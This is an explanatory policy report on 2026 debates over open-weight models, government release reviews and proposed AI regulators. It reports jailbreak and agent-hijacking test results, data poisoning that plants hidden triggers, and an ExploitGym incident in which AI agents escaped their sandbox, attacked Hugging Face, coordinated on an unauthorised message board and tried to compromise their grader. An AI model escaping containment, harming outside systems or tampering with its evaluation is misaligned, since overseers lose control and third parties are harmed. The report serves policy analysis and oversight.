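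American officials suspect that Chinese developers had unfair help. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) describes the allegation that these developers copied abilities from American models and sold subsidised versions in the West. A subsidy could explain how a developer afforded the training or why its own service is cheap, but it can't explain low prices at an American host that covers its own costs.

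But those low prices do not pay for training the next model, because the host keeps the revenue. The developer needs another source of income or another reason to publish. AI Frontiers concedes that only companies with other lucrative businesses may be willing to share expensive models, "and even then perhaps only for a time".

### Whether the Chinese models are safe to use

CAISI tested DeepSeek's models against American ones in 2025. With common jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents running on DeepSeek were on average 12 times more likely to obey an attacker's hidden instructions, for example in a web page they were reading. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives.

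The jailbreak figures matter less for misuse than they seem to, because a criminal with the weights can remove the refusals. The hijacking result should worry an honest business more, because the business would be the victim. Openness did not cause this weakness, since OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model. The Manhattan Institute suggests that easy jailbreaking may be deliberate Chinese policy, but CAISI's results are equally consistent with a developer putting little effort into safety.

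In 2025 the security company CrowdStrike found that R1 became up to 50% more likely to write seriously flawed code when a prompt mentioned subjects such as Tibet or the Uyghurs, even if those subjects were irrelevant to the task. In June 2026 the consultancy Booz Allen reported that three of the four Chinese coding models it tested wrote more vulnerable code when told that the user worked for the American government. Both companies sell security services, but anyone with the weights can repeat their experiments. This is harder with a hosted model because its developer may change it without notice.

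Running a Chinese model on one's own servers stops the developer from seeing the user's data, but it does not remove anything that training put into the model. Researchers at Anthropic and AISI found that as few as 250 poisoned documents could plant a hidden trigger in a language model. There is no public evidence that the Chinese state has done this, but no one can reliably rule it out by inspecting a model's weights.

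### Why a free model still needs chips and a cloud

Grogan distinguishes the cost of training a model, which a developer pays once, from the cost of running it, which recurs with each use. A free download removes only the training cost.

Running an open-weight model can require considerable hardware. DeepSeek V3, the base model for R1, has 671 billion parameters. It uses only 37 billion of them for each token, but the computer has to keep all of them in memory. At one byte each, they take up 671 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a company would need at least nine of them to serve even one customer.

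Most companies would run large open-weight models on rented hardware. They could choose between hosts and move if one raised its prices, but nearly all of those hosts would be buying chips from the same few suppliers. Nvidia has one reason to favour open weights, since wider use of open models would increase chip sales (Shepard, 2026). Smaller models such as Muse Glimmer avoid this dependence but are less capable.

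### The letter of July 2026

In July 2026 Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, introduced Kimi K3, an open-weight model that rivalled American companies' products. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said the government had evidence that Moonshot had built it by improper distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. China denied that its developers had distilled models unfairly and threatened reprisals, according to Shepard and Eastland in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*.

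Some officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open models. On 22 July a group representing 179 start-ups wrote to the administration that their businesses depended on foreign open models, AI Central's *Cui Bono* reports. Two days later Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organisations published "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". They asked policymakers to:

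- expand access to computing power for start-ups and researchers;
- invest in shared data, tools and tests;
- avoid "premature restrictions" on open models;
- treat distillation as an ordinary technique, and deal with unlawful copying through targeted laws and contracts.

The signatories did not mention China. They accepted that open weights carry distinct risks and allowed for "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms". They made no commitments of their own, so a company could sign without ever publishing a model. TechRadar thought the text was vague enough to be read in several ways.

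OpenAI and Google were not among the first 25 signatories but joined over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Axios had reported on 22 July that OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning Washington about powerful open models, which made OpenAI's signature look like a reversal. In the same article, however, OpenAI's spokesperson said that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness" and asked for a national framework for testing models. Around the time OpenAI signed, Altman told reporters that he was open to mandatory testing before release, as thezvi records. OpenAI's signature is therefore good evidence that it opposed a ban, but not that it opposed binding rules.

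Most signatories had something to gain. Nvidia sells chips, Amazon and Microsoft rent out servers, and start-ups want cheap models. Palantir had just expanded a partnership with Nvidia to build custom open-weight models for government agencies.

### The Open Secure AI Alliance

On 27 July Nvidia and more than 100 other organisations launched the Open Secure AI Alliance to share open tools for defending software and AI agents. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* asked governments to treat open models as defensive assets and warned against "blanket restrictions". Its main example was Hugging Face, which had used GLM-5.2 to analyse more than 17,000 actions by its attackers after closed models refused to help.

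The Alliance's most useful proposal may be its draft guidelines for sharing information about incidents, described in Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*. Members would report accidents and near misses in confidence, warn the people affected, look for recurring failures and publish advice, so that a company could learn from a competitor's mistake before repeating it.

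The Alliance has the usual weakness of voluntary schemes. The companies with the most embarrassing incidents have the most reason to stay silent, and Tech.eu reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were not members in October. When the site asked whether rivals would really share information, Nvidia's Mark Weatherford said that success depended on the participants and that hundreds of companies were waiting to be vetted by the Linux Foundation, the nonprofit that now runs the Alliance. The founding statement does not limit which models a member may publish.

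### Why Amodei did not sign

Amodei gave his reasons in a statement that Anthropic published on the day the Alliance launched. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than America has, and use it for military superiority or repression. He thinks it doesn't matter whether such a government publishes the weights, because the most dangerous model might be one that it trains in secret for its army. His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. He thinks open weights increase that risk, but that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not reduce it, because legitimate businesses are not the likely attackers.

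He also rejected two of the letter's claims: that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that in biology wide access would help attackers more, because defences take years to develop. He made three proposals instead.

America should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and crack down on smuggling. Amodei argues that without American chips, China cannot build more powerful models than America does. The Hindustan Times reports that Zhipu, the developer of GLM-5.2, says it trained the model entirely on Huawei's chips. If so, export controls won't keep China from publishing very capable models. Amodei's claim still holds, since GLM-5.2 was behind the best American models, but it is about which country leads, while someone defending a hospital's network cares about what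 attackers can download. The American government had meanwhile allowed limited sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to approved Chinese buyers, with a 25% surcharge.

Amodei wants to deter large-scale distillation, which he says lets Chinese developers get within a few months of the frontier with far fewer chips. He and the signatories both favour targeted measures but disagree about where to draw the line. Advocates of open models told Axios that treating distillation as theft could in effect restrict even models that weren't copied from others. An accused developer would struggle to prove that its training data contained no text from a competitor's model, since such text is all over the internet.

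**Dangerous capabilities.** Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should have to be tested for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Models from start-ups and universities that are well below that level would be exempt. Amodei wants the tests to settle whether open models are riskier, and thinks the tests would be effective only if China took part.

All three proposals would suit Anthropic commercially, as AI Central observes, because they would slow its Chinese competitors and protect its models from copying. Masnick (2026) adds, in the headline of *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, that the company "just wants to ban everything that makes them good". That is unfair to the third proposal, which would leave most open models alone, but it is a reasonable worry about the most capable ones. A strict test might fail all of them, as opponents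 of SB 1047 had feared, and Amodei does not say in the statement what should happen to a model that fails.

### Whether a binding rule can exempt every open model

Thezvi argued that no law can both permit every open release and deal with catastrophic risk. He was partly replying to people who opposed any bill that might one day let a regulator restrict open models. He complained that they objected even to a bill that in practice restricted only closed laboratories, because officials could later change the thresholds.

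A full exemption for open models would push the most dangerous models towards the one kind of release that nobody can reverse. Suppose Tamarack's model fails a mandatory test, and the law forbids Tamarack to sell access to it but exempts open models. Tamarack could then comply by publishing the weights. The critics are right about this, and better drafting would not solve the problem.

Exempting *nearly* every open model is much easier. A rule can apply only above a level of ability that few models reach, as Amodei proposes, and the EU already denies its open-model exemption to models that present systemic risk. Advocates of open release answer that today's frontier abilities will be ordinary next year, so a fixed threshold will eventually cover every open model. Regulators can raise the threshold as defences improve, but advocates would have to trust them to do so, and their argument began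 with distrust of regulators.

A Tech Policy Press article argues that any reason for government checks on closed models also applies to open ones. Some people think testing open models would be futile because users can remove the safeguards, sometimes within minutes. Testers can address this by removing the safeguards themselves and measuring what the model can then do, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

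The critics' argument is weaker on the alternative, an American rule with no exemptions. Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* points out that foreign open models will remain available whatever America requires of its own developers, and that someone making a biological weapon also needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. Such a rule therefore could not deal with catastrophic risk by itself either. It could still stop an American company from publishing a model more dangerous than any already in circulation, which would give defenders some extra months.

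### Whether precaution would leave the frontier to a few firms

AI Frontiers makes the advocates' case most fully. It argues that if companies and lawmakers keep open models behind the frontier because of uncertain risks, everyone else will have to rent the best AI from a handful of companies, which it calls "digital feudalism". Even rules on licensing, exports and liability that look neutral favour closed developers, who can comply more easily because they control who uses their models.

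A handful of companies already controlled the most advanced models in 2026, even though no American law prohibited open release. Training costs had kept most competitors out, and OpenAI and Meta had chosen to keep their best models closed. They cited safety, but they also had products to sell. Removing every legal obstacle would not require them to release those models openly.

Precautionary rules could do more damage just behind the frontier, where most of the competition came from Chinese open models. Hosts could offer these models cheaply, and researchers could study them. A rule that blocked the strongest ones would remove many customers' best alternative to the existing frontier developers. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

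Part of the advocates' case has also become outdated. In August 2025, AI Frontiers wrote that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. Since then, GLM-5.3 has produced working attacks on Firefox.

The two sides agree on more than their slogans suggest. AI Frontiers would accept required outside evaluations before release, with the findings shared with government bodies such as CAISI, and would restrict a model that posed an unacceptable risk if no less drastic measure would work. Amodei would base the decision on test results. They differ mainly over what to do when the results are unclear. AI Frontiers would release the model unless someone has confident evidence of danger. Amodei is more worried about biology, where confident evidence might arrive only after an attack.

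### Trading antitrust protection for open weights

Fear of antitrust law has held back a coordinated response to distillation, according to Just Security. A Manhattan Institute proposal by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer tries to offer both sides something. It would give laboratories legal protection only in return for scheduled open releases that pass an independent risk evaluation.

They argue that releases should follow a schedule because businesses can't plan around occasional ones. A hospital that builds its software on gpt-oss doesn't know whether OpenAI will ever publish a successor, whereas Chinese developers release new models often. Regular American releases would give hosts other models to sell at low prices and give customers an alternative to models with the security problems that CAISI found.

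Manhattan Institute's *New Policy Memo* acknowledges that the trade works only for a narrow range of models. A model has to be good enough to beat Chinese competitors, safe enough to publish, and different enough from the laboratory's best product not to reveal its secrets. That range may also shrink. Suppose the best Chinese open model scores 70 on some scale of dangerous ability, evaluators reject anything above 80, and each new Chinese release adds four points. The third release would score 82, and no American model could match it and pass. The laboratories would then argue that matching it adds little marginal risk, and the evaluators would have to give up either their limit or the trade.

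A release schedule also puts pressure on the evaluation. If a model failed in the month a release was due and the laboratory kept its antitrust protection without publishing anything, it would be rewarded for submitting models that fail. If it lost the protection, everyone involved would want the model to pass. A better rule might require the laboratory to publish a weaker model instead, provided the evaluators were independent enough to reject that one too.

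The word "capable" would cause similar trouble, because a laboratory that wants to protect its sales will publish the weakest model that qualifies. Published weights are also easier to distill than a hosted model, because nobody can limit how many outputs a competitor collects. The laboratories would therefore be making some distillation easier in exchange for protection against it.

*Position* (2025), an earlier proposal, avoids some of these difficulties by requiring frontier laboratories to release only "analog" models, a fraction of the size of their best ones, after a set delay. These models would be useful for safety research and more likely to pass an evaluation, but they would win few customers from Kimi K3.

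The trade might not increase competition as much as its supporters hope. It would let the largest developers work together and make the public depend on the same companies for open models. Smaller American firms that publish open models would have to compete with free ones from laboratories with far more money. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, warned in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* against letting AI companies form a "safety cartel". Congress could limit the protection to sharing information about attacks, and exclude agreements on prices or release dates.

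It also isn't obvious that the two halves of the trade belong together. If sharing information about attacks makes everyone safer, excluding a laboratory that won't publish its weights harms the public. Anthropic has never released an open-weight model, and it is one of the companies that Chinese developers are accused of copying. If it refused the trade, the other companies would have to defend themselves without information from one of the main targets.

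## Federal release reviews and the companies' plans for a regulator (April–August 2026)

In April 2026, three months before Amodei declined to sign the open-weights letter, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a finished model that it would not sell to the public. It gave access only to organisations it had chosen, so that they could repair their software before others had a comparable model. *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic's page describing the scheme, reports that the model found thousands of previously unknown flaws in critical infrastructure. The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software and promised up to $100 million in usage credits.

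Anthropic published a 244-page model card for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, this was the company's first model card for a model it did not offer commercially, and it announced no plans to release the model commercially. OpenAI had held back GPT-2 over hypothetical misuse, but the danger of Mythos Preview was easier to verify because partners such as Apple and Microsoft could check whether the flaws in their software were real.

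This was a strong example for supporters of self-regulation, since a company had given up sales because of its own test results, without any law requiring it to. But Anthropic alone decided which defenders got a head start. A hospital's software supplier that was not on the list had nobody to appeal to, and a competitor with a similar model could have sold it to everyone.

The announcement also changed minds in Washington. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes the Trump administration's approach as laissez-faire until "the Mythos scare". Officials who had cancelled Biden's reporting rules now had to decide how to handle the next model like Mythos.

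On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards meant to block hacking and sensitive biology. It also released Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, to a small group of defenders. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier, the company had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient.

### The June executive order

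President Trump had planned to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May, but postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects". In Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, the change of heart reportedly followed calls from his former AI czar, David Sacks, and other technology leaders. He signed a narrower version on 2 June. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a process with four parts:

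1. Agencies develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cyberattack and defence. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model still in development meets that threshold.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
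4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

Developers may decline to take part. The order sets no penalties, and no test result under it forbids a release. It covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered. Because the tests are classified, the public can't judge whether the NSA has set the threshold sensibly.

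Other parts of the order are meant to help defenders. The Treasury must form a clearinghouse with industry to find flaws, confirm them and distribute fixes. Homeland Security must make tools, including covered models where appropriate, easier to get for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The launch partners in Anthropic's Glasswing scheme were mostly large technology companies, so this could reach organisations that Glasswing had missed.

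Under one clause of the order, nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance for developing, publishing or releasing a model. Because the clause covers publishing, it gives open-weight developers the same assurance as closed ones. But it limits only that section, and another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the order voluntary in form, but noted the extensive system it created for reviewing models.

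### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used its existing export-control powers to order Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. American export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, and the directive covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive the first known American export-control action of its kind.

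Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no specific reason. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, which amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic wrote that the technique had found only minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. The US government, AISI and others had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours before launch, and nobody had found a jailbreak that worked across a wide range of cyber tasks.

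This account comes from Anthropic, which wanted its product back. The company had a good point that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, so a rule that one narrow jailbreak justifies a recall would stop nearly all releases. But the same jailbreak is more worrying in a model whose safeguards block greater abilities, and Anthropic had recently withheld a model of this class from the public.

Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce cleared Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers on 26 June, while Fable 5 stayed restricted. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) records that access returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter, seen by Reuters and reported by DW, that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively.

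Anthropic could comply within hours because its customers used the models through servers that it or its partners controlled. If it had published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, people abroad would have had copies for three days before the directive arrived.

### Whether OpenAI had permission to release GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before its launch, but the administration still asked it to limit the first release. On 26 June, OpenAI offered the model to only about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI had expected a staggered release but not government approval of each customer. OpenAI sent officials names and they gave feedback, according to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026).

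OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary but did not want it to become the "long-term default". Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cites a report by The Information that Altman had told employees much the same in a memo.

The evidence that OpenAI then needed permission for a wider launch is weaker. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, based on one unnamed source, that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" after tests by CAISI. An unnamed White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the limited release.

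The official was right about the executive order. But two weeks before OpenAI limited its release, the government had forced Anthropic to take two models off the market, and OpenAI had reason to fear the same treatment. Axios wrote that OpenAI agreed to the restrictions in the hope of avoiding that outcome. A company in that position can refuse a request, but it can't be confident that the government won't then force it to comply.

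Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, said in Fortune that the country now had an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called it a "backdoor licensing regime". Under ordinary licensing, an agency publishes its criteria, gives reasons for its decisions and can be taken to court. Roytburg and Nolan report that critics feared officials could use the informal regime to favour some companies over others and leave the losers without recourse. The reviews may still have been worthwhile for safety, but outsiders could not tell because they did not know which tests the models had to pass.

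### Four plans for something more permanent

Amodei had published his plan two days before the directive, in an essay called "Policy on the AI Exponential". Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes his call for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party" in four risk areas, including cybersecurity and biological weapons. His plan follows the example of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, and would let a federal agency block a dangerous model or reverse its release. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wants FAA-style testing for frontier AI releases* says the rules would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, or developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending.

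The directive therefore left Anthropic fighting a power similar to the one it had just asked for. Anthropic answered that the government should be able to block releases, but only through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts". This position is consistent, but it requires considerable trust that officials who disliked a model would follow the statute and not use export controls again.

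Google made a more limited proposal on 25 June, summarised in Walker (2026), *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*. An independent, industry-backed organisation under federal oversight would set safety standards for frontier models and verify developers' voluntary audits. Existing laws, adapted where necessary, would cover widely used applications and problems such as child safety and copyright.

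On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, went further than its parent company in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded regulator of American brokers. It would use benchmark scores to decide which models are at the frontier, and might update the benchmarks every quarter. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the American market.

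The body would test for cyber and biological dangers, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to evade its safeguards. It would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories on national security tests. It would first design tests with the developers' help, then later write its own and keep them secret, because a developer that knows the questions can train a model to answer them. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies.

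Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body running before the end of the year and that a majority of the board should be independent. In his essay, he says only that the board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers.

Altman set out his plan in the Financial Times. The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* describes it as an international forum like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in which access to models and markets would serve as leverage over countries that don't cooperate. OpenAI had published a separate domestic proposal in early June. Under that proposal, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), an evaluator would examine models but could not block their deployment.

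| Plan | Who writes standards | Who tests | Who pays | Who can stop a release | Open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | A federal agency | Qualified third parties | Government, or a pool it arranges | The agency | Covered if capable enough |
| Google | An industry-backed body under federal oversight | Independent auditors, if the developer agrees | Industry | Nobody | Not mentioned in Walker's summary |
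| Hassabis | A standards body under federal oversight | The body, with federal agencies and outside auditors | Mostly industry | Nobody at first; later, the body for the American market | Could be covered if at the frontier |
| Altman | An international forum | Independent outsiders | Not reported | The forum could restrict access; method not reported | Not reported |

The Next Web counts Altman among those who want a single body that can restrict access to dangerous models. An IAEA-style body would need a national regulator to stop an American company from releasing a model. The IAEA inspects nuclear sites under agreements with states and can report violations to the United Nations Security Council, but it doesn't license power stations.

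Leverage would be another difficulty. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposed an earlier version in which an international agency would share AI's benefits and monitor safeguards, and only countries that complied could import advanced chips. He thought chips suited this purpose because many steps in their production depend on one to three companies. Altman would instead use access to models and markets. A country that loses access to an OpenAI model can download Kimi K3, so the threat would matter mostly to countries that need the best models. Belfield acknowledges a weakness in his plan, which assumes that progress will keep depending on huge amounts of computing power.

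Both Amodei and Hassabis would exempt models well below the frontier, which partly answers the complaint that start-ups lack the lawyers and security teams for certification. The exemption wouldn't help an open-weight developer that reaches the frontier. Hassabis expects tested companies to gain prestige. Those companies would also work with the standards body to fix critical weaknesses found after release, but the fixes wouldn't reach copies of open weights that people had already downloaded. He told Axios that within 18 months open models might have the cyber abilities that were causing alarm at the time, as well as more serious biological and nuclear ones.

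### How FINRA gets its power

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organisation, but much of its power comes from federal law. With narrow exceptions, a firm that buys and sells securities for the public must register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and join FINRA. FINRA's funding comes mainly from members' payments, including fees based on their revenue, their trading and the number of people they register.

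FINRA writes detailed rules for its members' conduct, such as how they recommend investments to customers. It must file rule changes with the SEC, which publishes them for comment and must approve most of the important ones before they take effect. Some changes, including many to fees, can take effect immediately, but the SEC can suspend them.

FINRA's examiners inspect members' records and can demand documents and testimony. If they find violations, FINRA can fine a firm, suspend it or expel it, and bar individuals from the industry. Expulsion is a severe penalty because the firm can't simply carry on outside FINRA. A firm that disagrees can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

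A frontier AI body that companies set up by agreement would have almost none of this. Suppose Tamarack joins one and its new model fails a test a week before launch. The body tells it to wait, but Tamarack resigns and launches anyway. The body could publish the failure and keep Tamarack's last payment, and it might sue if Tamarack had signed a contract to wait, but Tamarack would still be in business, unlike an expelled broker.

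Contracts could provide for fees, inspections and even fines, but they would bind only the companies that chose to sign them. No public agency would have to approve the rules, so competitors might write standards that suited themselves, and a company that thought a ruling unfair could not appeal to an agency like the SEC. Antitrust law would also be a problem, especially for the slowdown Hassabis has in mind, because competitors who agree to release products more slowly need a convincing legal reason, even if their motive is safety.

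The president could provide federal oversight by executive order, but making membership compulsory would normally take an act of Congress. Hassabis writes that "formalisation" could quickly follow once the tests work, but he doesn't explain which law would require developers to pass them. Without a new law, Commerce could still make the voluntary tests compulsory in practice by threatening export controls against companies that ignored the body's findings, as events in June had already demonstrated. That would give the body real power but keep most of the faults that critics saw in the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6.

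### Who should pay for the standards

Three days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a FINRA-based proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy cite the report in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. Vinh Nguyen had worked on AI at the NSA, and Elham Tabassi at the federal standards institute. The three think that such a body could work but that its success depends on choices Hassabis left open.

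Nguyen and colleagues worry most about financial conflicts of interest. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that issued securities paid the agencies that rated those securities, and the ratings proved far too generous. FINRA tries to guard against such conflicts by having more public members than industry members on its board. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that this is enough, since public members can also acquire conflicts of interest.

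They would split the work instead. Neutral funders outside the industry would pay for writing the standards. AI companies would pay for shared testing tools, so that different evaluators' results were comparable. Public-interest institutions would carry out the evaluations, perhaps with RAND, a research organisation with long experience of classified work, alongside a civil-rights group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology. Companies would also have to commit money and access together for several years, so that none could quietly withdraw either. That access would include models they use only internally.

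This is a better safeguard than a board with the right number of outsiders, because the companies would not pay the people who define "safe". But Nguyen and colleagues don't identify who would provide the neutral funding. If it came from Congress, the body would need legislators' support every year. A small budget would also make it hard to hire the few people who know how to test these models, since the companies can pay them far more.

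Handling sensitive information is harder for an AI regulator than for FINRA. A test that shows how a model could attack a power grid is dangerous information, and a body with early access to every leading laboratory's models would be a target for foreign spies. Nguyen and colleagues want the regulator to publish ratings, send detailed findings to the developer in confidence, and classify only the most sensitive details. They want these rules set before the first alarming result, because officials tend to classify too much when nobody has set limits. They also want allied governments to have seats on the body, since those governments may not otherwise accept an American certificate.

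Their last objection is to the central part of Hassabis's plan, under which a model would eventually pass or fail a test before release. They write that there is no settled science of testing frontier models yet, so early results should be trusted only provisionally. They would certify a company's procedures and continuous monitoring rather than certify a model on the basis of a single test. Hassabis would start with voluntary tests for a similar reason.

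Continuous monitoring suits hosted models, which developers change often. For open weights, a regulator would still have to rely on the test before release.

### The opposition and the stalled order

Several competitors welcomed Hassabis's plan, though their praise didn't commit them to anything. The Next Web quotes Altman calling it "thoughtful" and Elon Musk calling it "a good starting point". Critics warned of regulatory capture, as they had over licensing in 2023.

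Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly questioned new AI regulation. Both companies had signed the July letter on open weights and had commercial reasons to object, but the two men may still be right about the risk to open developers. A regulator designed largely by three companies that mainly sell closed models would give open developers good reason to be suspicious, even if they had a few seats on its board.

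Zuckerberg and Huang's opposition may have been decisive. The White House had drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator, but the effort stalled after the two men spoke out, according to 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The article relays a 24 September report in The Information, which relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. Those people may be right about the draft without knowing why the effort stalled. The administration had been wary of AI regulation long before the two men objected, and it had already narrowed the June order after reported complaints from technology leaders.

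The same sources said the White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more. The three companies began planning their own standards body.

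## The laboratories' standards body and the White House accord (September–December 2026)

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned their standards body after an accident at OpenAI. In July 2026 OpenAI was using a set of tests called ExploitGym to measure how well its AI agents could exploit software flaws. About 1,200 agents escaped from the sandbox, the sealed computing environment meant to contain them. Roughly 95% of them ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, hundreds of the agents attacked Hugging Face's infrastructure. They also exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board and tried to compromise the system that was grading them. According to the firm, this was the first time a major laboratory had verifiably lost control of its own model during a test.

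Every camp used the incident to support its own position. Supporters of open weights pointed to the Chinese open model that had helped Hugging Face defend itself. The European Commission claimed authority over models that escape from testing. Dario Amodei said the incident showed that the industry's safeguards were inadequate.

The escape doesn't clearly favour open release, self-regulation or government rules. OpenAI had kept the research model private and it still caused harm, but publishing the weights would not have prevented the escape. The failure of OpenAI's own precautions counts against self-regulation. Many government rules would have failed too, because they apply when a company releases a model, and these agents escaped during a test. In October, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, warned that risks were now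 emerging earlier, during development.

### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", asking the industry to slow, but not stop, the improvement of its most capable models until safety research could catch up. He was worried about the July attack, and also that companies had begun using AI to build better AI, which shortens the time between generations of models. He thought agents might be able to shut down the internet in as little as six months, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

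His first step was to put outside evaluators inside each company. Organisations such as METR would have continuing access to internal systems and training, much as employees do. They would check that the company followed its safety procedures, report incidents as they happened and independently assess how models behaved. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors.

Amodei compared the evaluators to the federal supervisors who work inside large banks. But those supervisors answer to a government that can act on what they find, and a bank can't remove them. METR would be there at Anthropic's invitation, which Anthropic could withdraw unless a contract prevented it.

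Amodei's second step would have companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits. For example, a model that could break into software unaided at a certain rate would have to pass specified alignment tests before its developer trained it further or deployed it. Companies might also limit computing power for training, or the use of AI to improve AI. The third step would extend such limits to authoritarian countries, with international inspections.

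Evaluators inside every company would make an agreement to slow down easier to keep. In February, Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause because it expected competitors to carry on. Embedded evaluators could serve as the trusted inspector that Alder and Birch needed.

Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported the call for a slowdown, as Mondaq reports. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said she would invite the main laboratories to discuss how the EU could help. President Trump dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes", and Nvidia's Jensen Huang called predictions of catastrophe irresponsible, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

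### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Amodei conceded that some of this coordination would need government support, possibly including a waiver of antitrust law. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm.

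Suppose Alder and Birch each plan to launch a new model in March but agree to wait until September. For six months their customers must use older models, and neither company risks losing them to the other's new model. Two companies that cared only about profit might make the same deal. Holland & Knight warn that a court could treat such an agreement as a restriction of output, which is normally illegal whatever its purpose. The companies would face less legal risk if they funded safety research together and each decided separately when to launch.

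The firm cites an especially discouraging Supreme Court case, National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978). An engineers' association had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids led to unsafe structures. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous and said that such arguments belonged in Congress.

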